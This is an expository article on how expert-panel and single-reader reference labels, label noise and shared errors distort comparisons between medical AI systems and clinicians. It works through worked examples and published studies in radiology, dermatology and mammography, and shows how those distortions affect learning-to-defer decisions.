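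Suppose a hospital scores its model against one expert's labels and asks a second expert to settle only the cases where the model and the first expert disagree. A model with a true accuracy of 0.85 would score 0.87. A third, equally independent expert with a true accuracy of 0.80, who took no part in the labeling, would score 0.747. The model's lead would appear to be about 12 points instead of 5.

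A separate panel that doesn't see the expert's or the model's answers removes identity and inclusion. The FDA's definition of a reference standard already requires this, since the standard must not use the result of the new test. The panel doesn't remove shared errors, which is why the order is wrong again in (d). To remove those, the hospital needs an independent reference based on information that neither judge used, such as fluid drawn from the chest.

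Alkhattab and Bokhary draw the same distinction in their audit of 44 studies of AI for dental X-rays and scans. In 33 of them, the labels came from people who read the same images the model was given. They found no study in which the model's output had entered those labels, so incorporation bias wasn't the main problem. Neither the model nor the reader can detect a lesion that the image doesn't show, so the label will omit it even if the reader never sees the model's output.

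If the hospital knows how accurate its labels are, it might try to correct the score by arithmetic instead. With independent errors, the formula rearranges to

a = (score − (1−r)) / (2r−1).

For the separate panel with independent errors, this gives the expert's true accuracy, 0.80. When the expert is on the panel, it gives 0.93, which is wrong but looks believable. In the blind-spot example it gives 1.009, an accuracy of more than 100%, so the hospital can at least tell that something is wrong. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test two published corrections for sensitivity and specificity. One worked well when the errors were independent, but both failed when the errors of the test and the reference were clearly correlated.

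### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. The pathologists in Elmore's study chose among four diagnoses, so for every biopsy there were three ways to be wrong. Let q be the chance that the judge and R give the same answer when both are wrong. The score becomes

P(judge = R) = a·r + Cov + q[(1−a)(1−r) + Cov].

With two possible answers, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With four possible answers and wrong ones spread evenly over the three alternatives, q is one third. The expert with a separate, independent panel would then score 0.724 instead of 0.738.

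The value of q can differ between the expert and the model. Pathologists who misjudge atypia may often make the same wrong diagnosis as their colleagues, while a model's mistakes may be more scattered. The expert then gains more than the model, even if the two are equally often wrong on cases where R is also wrong. For multi-class questions, a hospital therefore needs to know which mistakes its experts share as well as how many.

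*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) avoids this complication when comparing the errors of people and image-recognition networks. The task had 16 categories, but the researchers recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Two wrong answers count as an overlap even if one is "dog" and the other "chair", so the overlap expected by chance keeps the two-class form, with the two accuracies in place of a and r. Scoring answers this way requires an accepted correct answer for every image, which researchers don't have when they match an expert directly against R.

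### When the model shares the mistakes

In all four examples, the model's errors were independent of the experts' errors. Training a model to predict R can remove this independence, because the model also learns systematic mistakes in R that are predictable from the image. For example, it can learn that experts call a certain kind of effusion normal, though it can't learn an expert's random slips from the image.

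Suppose the model in (d) has learned the blind spot. It is wrong on every case in the blind spot and right on 17 in 18 of the others, so its accuracy is still 0.85. But its score against the panel rises from 0.758 to 0.923, which is 5 points higher than a perfect model would score.

This model beats the original expert's score of 0.876 by 4.7 points, close to its true lead of 5. Both have the blind spot, so their covariances with R nearly cancel in the difference. The ranking is right, although both scores are too high.

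The comparison fails badly for a doctor who doesn't share the blind spot. A doctor from another specialty with an accuracy of 0.90, whose errors are independent of the panel's, would score only 0.795. The model would appear 13 points more accurate than this doctor, when it is actually 5 points less accurate. The deferral rule would therefore leave every case to the model, including those in the blind spot, where the model is always wrong and the doctor would be right nine times in ten. Sending only those cases to the doctor would raise the system's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.94.

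The bias can therefore favour either side, depending on whose errors are more like the label's. Geirhos and colleagues found that, on line drawings and images with misleading textures, standard networks shared hardly any errors with people beyond what chance would produce. The networks shared more errors with each other than people did with each other. The images were altered pictures of everyday objects, and the networks had not learned from the participants' answers, so the result doesn't show that the errors of a model trained on radiologists' reports would be as independent of radiologists' errors.

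Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how much disease a dental X-ray model would catch if it copied its readers. Their example model has a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%, scored against the labels of readers who catch only 27% of the disease, as in the cadaver study. If the model responds to disease only through what those readers would have marked, it catches about 26% of the disease. If its errors are independent of the readers' errors, the reported sensitivity is too low. They stress that we can't determine which case applies from data labelled by the same readers.

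Two studies evaluated the same commercial platform. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that specialists read without seeing the X-ray results. Clinicians' sensitivity in the second study was 65.3%. The studies also differed in their patients, size and design, so the reference standard may explain only part of the drop.

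Even moderate dependence between two tests' results can have a large effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all typhoid cases and gives no false positives. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, a new test that actually detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%. The reference test also misses most of the infected patients that the new test misses, so the comparison counts them as healthy.

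Shared errors inflate a judge's score only when they add more points than the judge loses to label errors. For overall accuracy, this means that 2·Cov must exceed (2a−1)(1−r). For sensitivity and specificity, the direction of the bias also depends on how common the disease is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show this in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*, using a test and a reference that both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and make moderately dependent errors. The test's sensitivity looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity.

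With a covariance of 0.08 in both groups, the apparent sensitivity is 69% if 10% of patients have the disease and 89% if 90% have it. The apparent accuracy is 84% in both cases. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see the same modest overestimate each time and miss that sensitivity was underestimated in the first case and overestimated in the second.

### When the software has a vote

A 2025 dispute in veterinary radiology concerned a study in which an AI system's own labels helped determine the ground truth it was scored against. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025) gave 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats to a widely used program, SignalRAY, and to 11 specialist radiologists, each of whom reported on about half of the sets. The researchers coded every finding as normal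 or abnormal, and counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of the observers, including the software, had called it abnormal.

SignalRAY matched this consensus on 90.2% of findings, compared with 91.0% for the best radiologist and 87.5% for the median radiologist. The study concluded that the software performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist, although it caught only 69% of abnormal findings, fewer than most of the radiologists.

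In their commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called including the software's own output "a form of circular logic". They also objected that nobody had checked the findings against surgery, pathology or the animals' later health. Ndiaye and colleagues had acknowledged that the consensus might sometimes be wrong, especially on ambiguous findings.

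The circularity may not have favoured the software over the radiologists, because every radiologist also had a vote on the findings they reported. An average of about five and a half radiologists read each set, so each vote was one among six or seven. That probably inflated the scores of both the software and the radiologists by a few points, which could be as much as the software's 2.7-point lead over the median radiologist.

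Removing only the software's vote would have made the comparison less fair, because each radiologist would still have helped write the labels and the software would not have, as in (b). A fairer method would be to compare the software with a given radiologist using only the other radiologists' votes.

That would still leave shared errors. The 11 radiologists had similar training, so they might overlook the same things. The study also counted a finding as normal whenever an observer didn't mention it, so radiologists who habitually leave out minor findings would agree with one another about them. The software gave an explicit result for each finding, and might have lost points for being right about something that most of the radiologists hadn't thought worth writing down. It might equally have learned the same habits from its training data. We can't tell from the votes alone which of these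 happened.

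## What label noise and disagreement do to the deferral rule

Some label errors favour nobody. A radiologist clicks "no fluid" while meaning "fluid", or a clerk attaches a report to the wrong X-ray. Mistakes like these have nothing to do with what the expert or the model finds difficult, so both covariances in the agreement formula are zero and only the shrinkage remains:

measured gap = (2r − 1)(h − m).

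The gap keeps its sign as long as r exceeds one half, and the sign for each kind of case is all the deferral rule needs if asking the expert costs nothing. With enough records, it then makes the same choices as it would with perfect labels. (With four possible answers and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the labels need to be right only more than a quarter of the time.)

Label noise raises the number of cases needed to compare the expert with the model. The label cannot show which is more accurate when they give the same answer, but when they differ on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches R. The number of cases needed to detect a gap in accuracy is roughly proportional to one over the square of the measured gap, and noise shrinks that gap. Labels that are right 80% of the time therefore require about 2.8 times as many cases as perfect labels, and labels that are right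 60% of the time require about 25 times as many.

### When asking has a cost

Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time on one kind of X-ray, the model is right 80% of the time, and the hospital sets the penalty for asking, c, at 0.07. The true gain from asking is 0.10, so the system should ask. But if the labels are right only 80% of the time, the expert agrees with them at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the model at a rate of 0.68. The measured gain is then 0.06, which is less than the penalty, so the system doesn't ask. Over 1,000 such X-rays, the hospital gets 100 extra wrong answers and avoids 1,000 consultations, which by its own penalty are equivalent to only 70 wrong answers.

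The noise has the same effect as raising the penalty for deferring. The system defers only when h − m exceeds c/(2r − 1), which here is about 0.117 instead of 0.07. The hospital chose its penalty based on real errors, but the system measures the gain in matches with R. A hospital that knew r could correct for this by multiplying the penalty by 2r − 1, which would lower it to 0.042, and the system would then defer.

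### When the expert's time is limited

A hospital may instead have a fixed number of radiologist hours. The system then ranks cases by measured gain and defers from the top of the list until the hours run out. Label noise at the same level everywhere would not change the ranking, because it would shrink every gain by the same factor. The ranking can change when some kinds of case have worse labels than others.

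Suppose consulting the radiologist about effusions in unusual places has a true gain of 0.10, but their labels for these cases are right only 60% of the time. The measured gain is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. For ordinary effusions, the true gain is 0.04 and the labels are right 95% of the time, so the measured gain is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. With 100 cases of each kind and time for 100 consultations, the system sends the radiologist all the ordinary ones. The hospital gains four correct answers, when it could have gained ten by sending the unusual ones. No single correction to the penalty fixes this, because the hospital would need to know how often the labels are right for each kind of case.

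Labels tend to be worse on hard cases. The pathologists in Elmore's study agreed with the reference much less on atypia than on invasive cancer, so a hospital that took its labels from single pathologists would have much noisier labels for atypia. Atypia is also where the hospital would most want to know whether a specialist does better than the software, because on easy cases both are usually right and it hardly matters which one answers.

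*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies cascades, in which one model passes some of its cases to a second, usually larger one. The simplest rule passes on whatever the first model is unsure about. On a set of photographs with 60% label noise, this rule did significantly worse than one that estimated the difference between the two models' errors. This is likely because the first model is unsure about badly labelled photographs as well as difficult ones, and even a better model can't predict a random label. Not passing on the badly labelled cases makes sense if the aim is to match R, but in a hospital they may include patients whom the radiologist would have diagnosed correctly.

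Random noise in a simulation can also be correlated with the experts' answers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) flips some true labels to a randomly chosen wrong class and then has its skilled experts give the resulting labels, which is the same error as letting the experts write the labels. Nobody could predict a random flip by looking at the case. If 20% of labels flip, such an expert scores 100% in their own field against the resulting labels but matches the original true labels only 80% of the time, while a model that always found the true class would score 80%.

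### A careless reader or an unclear image

A label can be wrong because the labeller made a mistake or because the image does not contain the answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) calls the first annotation uncertainty and the second inherent uncertainty. Training the labellers better or hiring more of them reduces annotation uncertainty, but reducing inherent uncertainty requires more information about the patient.

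Suppose five radiologists split three to two over whether an X-ray shows fluid. Perhaps the image is clear and two of them were rushing. An expert with time to look might be right about such images 95% of the time and the model 75%, so the true gain in accuracy from deferring would be 0.20. The measured gain would be only 0.04 if the labels were right 60% of the time.

Or perhaps the image is blurred, and 60% of patients with images like it have fluid. Then nobody who sees only the image can be right more than 60% of the time. If the model already answers "fluid", even the best expert can't improve on it without other information, such as an earlier scan. The hospital sees a three-to-two split either way, but consulting another reader of the same image is worthwhile only if the image is clear.

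Repeat readings help a little in explaining why labels disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct ground truth, notes that radiologists disagree with their own earlier readings as well as with each other. Differences in training can't explain why one person gives both answers to a question that has one right answer. But a radiologist might reverse a reading because of an earlier slip or because the image is a close call.

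A dataset that stores only one label per case loses even the record of how the experts split. *Position* describes mushroom data whose labels are "edible" and "poisonous", although the edibility of some mushrooms was unknown and nobody recorded which ones. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same problem with majority votes on bone marrow samples, where readers disagree often enough to change the diagnosis for some patients.

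### A distribution in place of a single label

Stutz and colleagues keep the uncertainty by replacing R with a distribution over plausible labels (*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, *Medical Image Analysis*, 2025).

Their method starts with several experts' answers to the same case. A statistical model infers probabilities that could have produced those answers, such as 50% for one skin condition and 30% for another. Because a few answers are compatible with many sets of probabilities, the method draws many sets (1,000 per case in the main experiments) and finds the most probable condition in each. The case's annotation certainty is the share of sets in which the same condition is most probable. If a classifier offers three possible diagnoses, its score is the share of sets whose most probable condition is among those three.

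They applied this to a collection of skin photographs with 419 possible conditions, for which dermatologists had given ranked lists of diagnoses. For one patient, the lists of six dermatologists included both haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. The older method weights each diagnosis by one divided by its rank and picks the condition with the highest total, here haemangioma. Two classifiers that both offered haemangioma would be equally right by that label. But melanoma sometimes came first in the sampled probabilities. Under one of the two statistical models they tried, a classifier that omitted melanoma scored 0.70 and one that included it scored 1.00.

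At least a quarter of the cases had an annotation certainty well below 1. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4% depending on which set of probabilities counted as the truth, and evaluation against single labels usually gave scores that were too high. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk raised the certainty, but many cases remained uncertain, so a hospital checking the software's performance on high-risk patients could not always tell which patients were high-risk.

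Two American dermatologists then reviewed some of the cases with the lowest certainty. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. This was an informal exercise with two people and hand-picked cases. If they were right, showing those photographs to another dermatologist would achieve little, but referring the patients to a doctor who could examine them might help.

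Label noise and disagreement are far less of a problem with everyday photographs. In CIFAR-10, which Mozannar and Sontag used for their simulated crowdworker, only 178 of the 10,000 test images had a certainty below 99%.

A label can have high certainty and still be wrong. The method assumes that the experts' answers are independent given the underlying probabilities, and Stutz and colleagues note that with enough experts, the certainty will typically approach 1 whatever the truth is. If every dermatologist confuses the same two conditions, the certainty will be high and the label wrong. The researchers also found no good way to decide how much to trust the experts, so they reported results for a range of trust levels.

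Scoring against a distribution would also fail to restore a gain that noise has shrunk. Suppose the distribution gives 0.6 to the true answer and 0.4 to the false one, and each judge's score is the probability given to their answer. A right answer then scores only 0.2 more than a wrong one, so a true gain of 0.10 still appears as 0.02. However, the hospital would know that these cases were uncertain.

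### Scores at each level of agreement

Shrinkage can make a weak model look like an expert. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why by comparing an expert's answers to coin tosses. R is the majority label of a panel, and p is the share of the panel that voted for it. They assume that another expert with similar training would answer R with probability p. On N cases with the same p, the number of times this expert matches R follows a binomial distribution. The expert's expected accuracy is therefore p, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N).

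On 100 cases with three-to-two splits, p is 0.6. The expert has a 98% chance of matching R at least 50 times, but less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching it at least 80 times. If p is 0.9, the chance of at least 80 matches is at least 99%. The expected number of matches from guessing is 50 in both situations, so the expert's expected lead over a guesser is 10 matches on the disputed cases and 40 when p is 0.9.

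Elangovan and colleagues also suggest that p is the expected accuracy of any classifier, human or machine. The coin toss describes another member of the same group, so it doesn't support that claim. Software could learn to predict the group's majority better than a typical member does. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study by Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 score of 67% and people reached 57%, a result they consider unsurprising given chance variation.

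They tested the coin-toss model on the CheXpert test set, using the five labellers' separate votes on nine findings. They scored the dataset's three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models that newer models have since overtaken. The three radiologists' average accuracy was 0.95 when all five labellers agreed and 0.63 when they split three to two, close to the predicted 0.60. Accuracy here means agreement with R, so the drop could come from worse labels as well as worse reading.

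Their most striking example is cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. They compare radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 by F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct. Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, a gap of 0.02. On the X-rays where all five labellers agreed, the gap was 0.35.

| Finding and panel vote | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Accuracy gap | F1 gap |
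|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, 3–2 | 142 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Cardiomegaly, 4–1 | 196 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly, 5–0 | 162 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Cardiomegaly, all | 500 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
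| Support devices, all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The jump for cardiomegaly comes more from how F1 is calculated than from the quality of the labels. Only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart by the panel's vote. The only counts that fit Gemini 3's rounded scores are four of the six found and 13 false alarms. F1 doesn't count correctly cleared normal X-rays, so the false alarms lower it sharply. Measured by accuracy, the gap was 0.06 overall and 0.07 at full agreement. Calling all 162 hearts normal would have given an accuracy of 0.96, well above Gemini 3's. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that an expert who matches 90% of labels would have an F1 of only 0.15 if 1% of cases were positive.

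The evidence from support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is stronger. Nearly half of the unanimous X-rays showed one, and the accuracy gap rises from 0.05 to 0.26 as agreement grows. The level of agreement also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the three-to-two cases, but Gemini 3 was clearly ahead where the panel agreed. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, four language models scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on three-to-two cases and between 0.69 and 0.89 on unanimous ones.

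Label noise would produce this pattern, but so would a real narrowing of the gap on hard cases. If the labels on the X-rays with three-to-two votes are all correct, the true gap for support devices is the measured 0.05. If only 60% of them are correct, the true gap is 0.25, about the same as at full agreement. Fifty X-rays are too few to estimate even the measured gap precisely.

A split vote does not establish whether the majority is right. Suppose five readers make independent mistakes and each is right 80% of the time on every X-ray. A three-to-two majority is then also right 80% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel, leaving one reader's vote. If the readers split because the image was unusually difficult, the majority might be right less often.

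### The simulated radiologist in the German data

Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms from the German screening programme. The data come from Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In that programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

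The reanalysis used the two readings as labels and added the conference's decision when they differed. No other radiologist's reading was available to score, so the "human" in this comparison is one of the reference labels, drawn at random. Its score, averaged over five draws, was 0.67 on disputed mammograms and 1.00 on undisputed ones.

Both figures follow from the method. Two readers who disagree, plus a conference that sides with one of them, always produce a two-to-one majority, and a random draw from those three labels matches the majority two times in three. When the labels all agree, the draw always matches. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated score matches the expected one for this reason. The 0.67 therefore doesn't measure how well radiologists read disputed mammograms, and would have been the same if they had all been guessing. The third label also isn't independent,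 because the conference includes both original readers and a head radiologist.

The software's score has a different problem. The reported gap of 0.42 at full agreement puts the software's accuracy at 0.58, but the software, Vara MG, does not classify every case. It tags some mammograms as normal, raises an alarm on a few highly suspicious ones and leaves the rest to the radiologists. In the group that radiologists read without its help, it tagged 53% as normal and would have raised an alarm on 1.6%.

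Eisemann and colleagues also report how many of the mammograms in this group went to a conference. Among those that did not, the software tagged about 57% as normal, close to its reported accuracy of 0.58. The reanalysis therefore appears to have treated every mammogram without a "normal" tag as one the software had called suspicious. If so, deferring lowered the software's measured accuracy. The German programme also recorded which women turned out to have breast cancer, but the reanalysis scored the software only against the radiologists' findings.

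### Sorting test cases by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers collect several labels per case whenever even experts score poorly, and report results separately for each level of agreement. For yes-or-no questions, they distrust conclusions from overall scores below 80%. They also want researchers to report each group's size and share of positive cases, which would have exposed the weakness of the cardiomegaly example.

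This is good advice for comparing two judges when the labellers' mistakes are independent. Unanimous labels are then more likely to be right, so 2r − 1 is closer to 1 and the measured gap is closer to its true size.

Shared errors can reverse that advantage. The three experts from the previous section all misread the same tenth of cases and are each independently right 8 times in 9 on the rest. They all agree on 73% of cases, including the tenth they all misread. Their unanimous labels are right 86.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for their two-to-one labels.

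On the unanimous cases, a fourth expert with the same blind spot scores 0.903 and the model scores 0.753, even though the model is more accurate. The expert's false lead is 15 points on these cases, compared with 12 over all cases. On the disputed cases, the expert scores 0.802 and the model scores 0.772, and the expert is in fact more accurate. A hospital that trusted only the unanimous cases would have discarded the cases where the scores ranked the expert and the model correctly.

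Even if the errors are independent, a large advantage for the radiologist on unanimous cases doesn't establish the same advantage on cases where radiologists disagree. The CheXpert panel was unanimous about cardiomegaly on 162 of 500 X-rays, and a deferral system also has to decide who should read X-rays like the other 338.

The system also has to choose whether to defer before a panel has voted on a new patient's X-ray. A hospital could train a second model to predict from the image how much a panel would disagree. For cases with high predicted disagreement, the hospital could treat a positive measured gain as a minimum for the true gain, because independent noise can only shrink the measured gain as long as most labels are right. But if the expert and the labellers make the same mistakes, the measured gain may be too high.

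## How panels and adjudication make a reference label

Researchers who don't trust one person's labels usually ask several experts and combine their answers. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that did this. Of the studies that gave the panel's size, 46% used two people and 29% used three. Only 36% of all the studies explained how the panel handled disagreements. How a panel settles them determines whose opinion becomes R and whether the expert being scored helped decide it.

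### Five ways to settle a label

The simplest procedure is to let one senior expert label every case. That person's habits become the standard for everyone else, and if the hospital later scores the expert's labels against that standard, they get 100% because they are the same labels. Researchers still do this. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* lists an evaluation in Chile that relied on a single ophthalmologist's readings to test software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

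In a majority vote, an odd number of experts answer separately and the most common answer becomes the label. The experts can't persuade each other, although those who trained together may vote alike. The scored expert can be one of the voters, which adds about 10 points to their score on a panel of three independent experts with an accuracy of 0.80. With more than two possible answers, there may be no majority. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. Those eyes were probably among the hardest to grade, the ones a deferral system most needs to learn about.

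A panel of three needs fewer readings if two experts read every case and the third reads only the cases on which they differ. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* used this method to label chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. For a yes-or-no question, the method produces the same labels as a majority vote among all three, as long as the third expert doesn't see the earlier answers. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of cases, so the third reads only 32%.

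The third reader answers only the cases where the first two disagree, and that answer becomes the label, so a deferral system trained on these records would learn that the third reader is never wrong. The first two readers also score well, because the label matches both of them when they agree and one of them when they don't. Two readers who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time and average 75% accuracy against the label.

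Panel members can also discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. In *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists separately checked the chest X-rays of 477 patients for seven kinds of finding. They gave identical answers for 57% of the patients, then re-read the other 203 patients' X-rays together. One had more than 20 years of experience and the other more than five. The more senior or more confident person may win such discussions, and the final label doesn't record who gave way.

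An expert who took part in the panel's discussion has accepted every final label. If the hospital scores that expert's original answers against those labels, it will mark wrong only the answers the expert later changed. A stubborn panel member can therefore score higher than an equally accurate colleague who is more willing to change their mind.

Finally, the panel can pass its disagreements to a senior adjudicator, whose opinion becomes the label on the disputed cases. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) combined this with discussion. Two retina specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after three turns each, a separate senior specialist decided. In a hospital, the senior specialist may also receive the hardest deferred cases,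 and would then look infallible on the cases the others had disagreed about.

Readers of a published study often can't tell how much of this applies. Bertens and colleagues found 53 studies that mentioned whether the panel had seen all the test results. In 21 of them, the panel saw everything available, which could include the result of the test under evaluation. Reporting has not improved much since. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) proposed 20 items that studies with expert panels should report. The 30 published studies they checked left out a third of these items on average.

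### What more voters can add

Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time. With five voters, the majority is right if all five are right (32.77%), exactly four are (40.96%) or exactly three are (20.48%), which adds up to 94.21%. With nine voters, the majority is right 98.0% of the time.

These gains depend on every voter being more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of case. Suppose three quarters of cases are easy and each expert is right on 95% of them, but on only 35% of the rest. Each expert's overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy cases but only 28.2% of the hard ones, because two experts who share a tendency to misread an image will usually outvote the third. The panel's overall accuracy is 81.5%.

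A panel of five does slightly worse, at 0.808. Its accuracy on the easy cases can barely improve, and its accuracy on the hard cases falls to 23.5%. As the panel grows, its labels become more consistent, but their accuracy falls toward 0.75, the share of easy cases.

### Ten experts and five references

In *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how using experts' labels as the reference standard affects a comparison between radiologists and software. They used 100 chest X-rays from a hospital in Seoul. Fifty came from patients whose lung cancer a pathologist had confirmed, and fifty from people whose CT scans showed nothing abnormal, so every X-ray had an independent reference.

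Ten thoracic radiologists from seven institutions marked anything on the X-rays that might be cancer, without seeing the scans or any information about the patients. The researchers turned these readings into five kinds of reference label:

- the answer of the most experienced expert, who had 18 years in the specialty;
- a majority vote of seven experts;
- the consensus that two experts at one institution reached in a meeting;
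- the consensus that three experts at another institution reached in a meeting;
- the output of a latent class model, which infers the likeliest answer from the pattern of agreement among all ten.

The study compared 502 possible panels drawn from the ten experts to choose the size of the voting panel. Panels of three caught 65.3% of the cancers on average, panels of five 66.3%, panels of seven 67.3% and panels of nine 68.0%. If the experts had been equally good and had missed cancers independently, the result for panels of three would imply that each expert caught about 60% alone, and panels of nine would have caught about 74%. The actual gain from three voters to nine was 2.7 percentage points, less than a third of the gain expected under those assumptions.

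Part of the reason is that eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray. Larger panels did get rid of false alarms, and specificity rose from 98.4% with three voters to 100% with seven.

Ten other radiologists and Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial AI system, then read the same X-rays. None of these radiologists had helped make any of the references, so neither identity nor inclusion could affect their scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the lead in percentage points.

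| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | Radiologists' score | AI's score | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | taken as correct | 80.3 | 91.0 | 10.7 |
| Most experienced expert | 82.1 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Majority of seven | 84.3 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 2.1 |
| Consensus of two | 81.1 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 3.2 |
| Consensus of three | 79.2 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 1.1 |
| Latent class model | 86.3 | 87.3 | 92.7 | 5.4 |

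The AI was ahead on every reference, but the majority vote reduced its lead from 10.7 points to 2.1. The majority's labels were right 84.3% of the time (r = 0.843), so independent label errors would have multiplied the lead by 2r − 1 = 0.686, leaving about 7.3 points. The remaining 5.2 points of the drop must come from the difference in covariance, because the radiologists shared more of the panel's errors than the AI did.

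The AI also shared some of the experts' errors. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the agreement formula would have given it a score of about 78% against the majority vote, but it scored 88.6%. Huh and colleagues suggest that the experts and the other radiologists tended to notice only clearly visible nodules, and that the AI learned the same tendency because it was trained on X-rays in which experts could see the cancer.

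The discussions didn't produce better labels than the most experienced expert alone. The consensus of three was the least accurate of the five references. However, each consensus came from a single meeting, each with a different group, so these results don't separate the effect of discussion from the ability of the people who took part.

The change was even more misleading for false alarms. With the majority vote as the reference instead of pathology and CT, the AI's specificity fell from 100% to 85.5%, below the radiologists', which fell from 94.2% to 87.9%. The panel had labelled about 16 of the 50 cancer X-rays as normal, and the AI had flagged nine or ten of those, so these correct detections were counted as false alarms.

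### How the shift changes a deferral decision

The choice of reference can matter because a deferral system compares the AI with radiologists separately for each kind of image. On some kinds, they may be equally accurate. If the system had to treat all these X-rays alike, the choice wouldn't matter, because the AI is more accurate under every reference and the system would never defer to a radiologist.

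Suppose the radiologist and the AI are equally accurate, the shared errors are as large as they were with the majority vote, and the hospital sets the penalty for consulting the radiologist at 0.04. There is no true gap for noise to shrink, so the shared errors alone produce a measured gap of about 5 points in the radiologist's favour. That exceeds the penalty, so the system consults the radiologist on every such image. Over 1,000 images, the total penalty is equivalent to 40 wrong answers, and the hospital gets no more right answers than the AI would have given alone.

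The same shift affects a radiologist who is deciding whether to consult the AI. Huh and colleagues had their ten radiologists read the X-rays again a month later with the AI's results on the screen. Their accuracy rose by 4.6 points, from 80.3% to 84.9%, when measured against pathology and CT, and by 0.5 points when measured against the majority vote. If a hospital thought the software was worth its cost only for a gain of at least 2 points, it would use the software if it measured accuracy against pathology and CT or against the latent class model (2.6 points), but would reject it if it used any of the other four references.

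An experiment with 100 X-rays can't establish how large these effects usually are. With 91 right out of 100, a 95% confidence interval for the AI's accuracy runs from about 84% to 95%. Huh and colleagues report much narrower intervals, but these describe averages over 100 resamplings of the same X-rays. The large drop in the AI's lead is better evidence than the small differences between the expert references. Every radiologist read the images without the AI first, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

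Half the patients had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. The majority vote's mistakes were all missed cancers, so their effect on overall accuracy depends on how common cancer is. If 1% of patients had cancer and the panel still missed 31% of those cancers, only about 0.3% of labels would be wrong. Those errors could change the accuracy gap by at most 0.6 points, but the bias in sensitivity would remain.

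The experiment also covers only one task and one version of one program, now several years old. Two of the four researchers had received grants from Lunit, and one held stock options in it. The result favours the company because it implies that comparisons with expert labels understate how well its product performs. But the independent reference came from pathologists and CT scans, and the arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on who funded earlier research.

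### What discussion changed for retinopathy

Google researchers found that discussion could change many labels. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade photographs of the eye as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy. The specialists first worked alone, then met to settle every disagreement.

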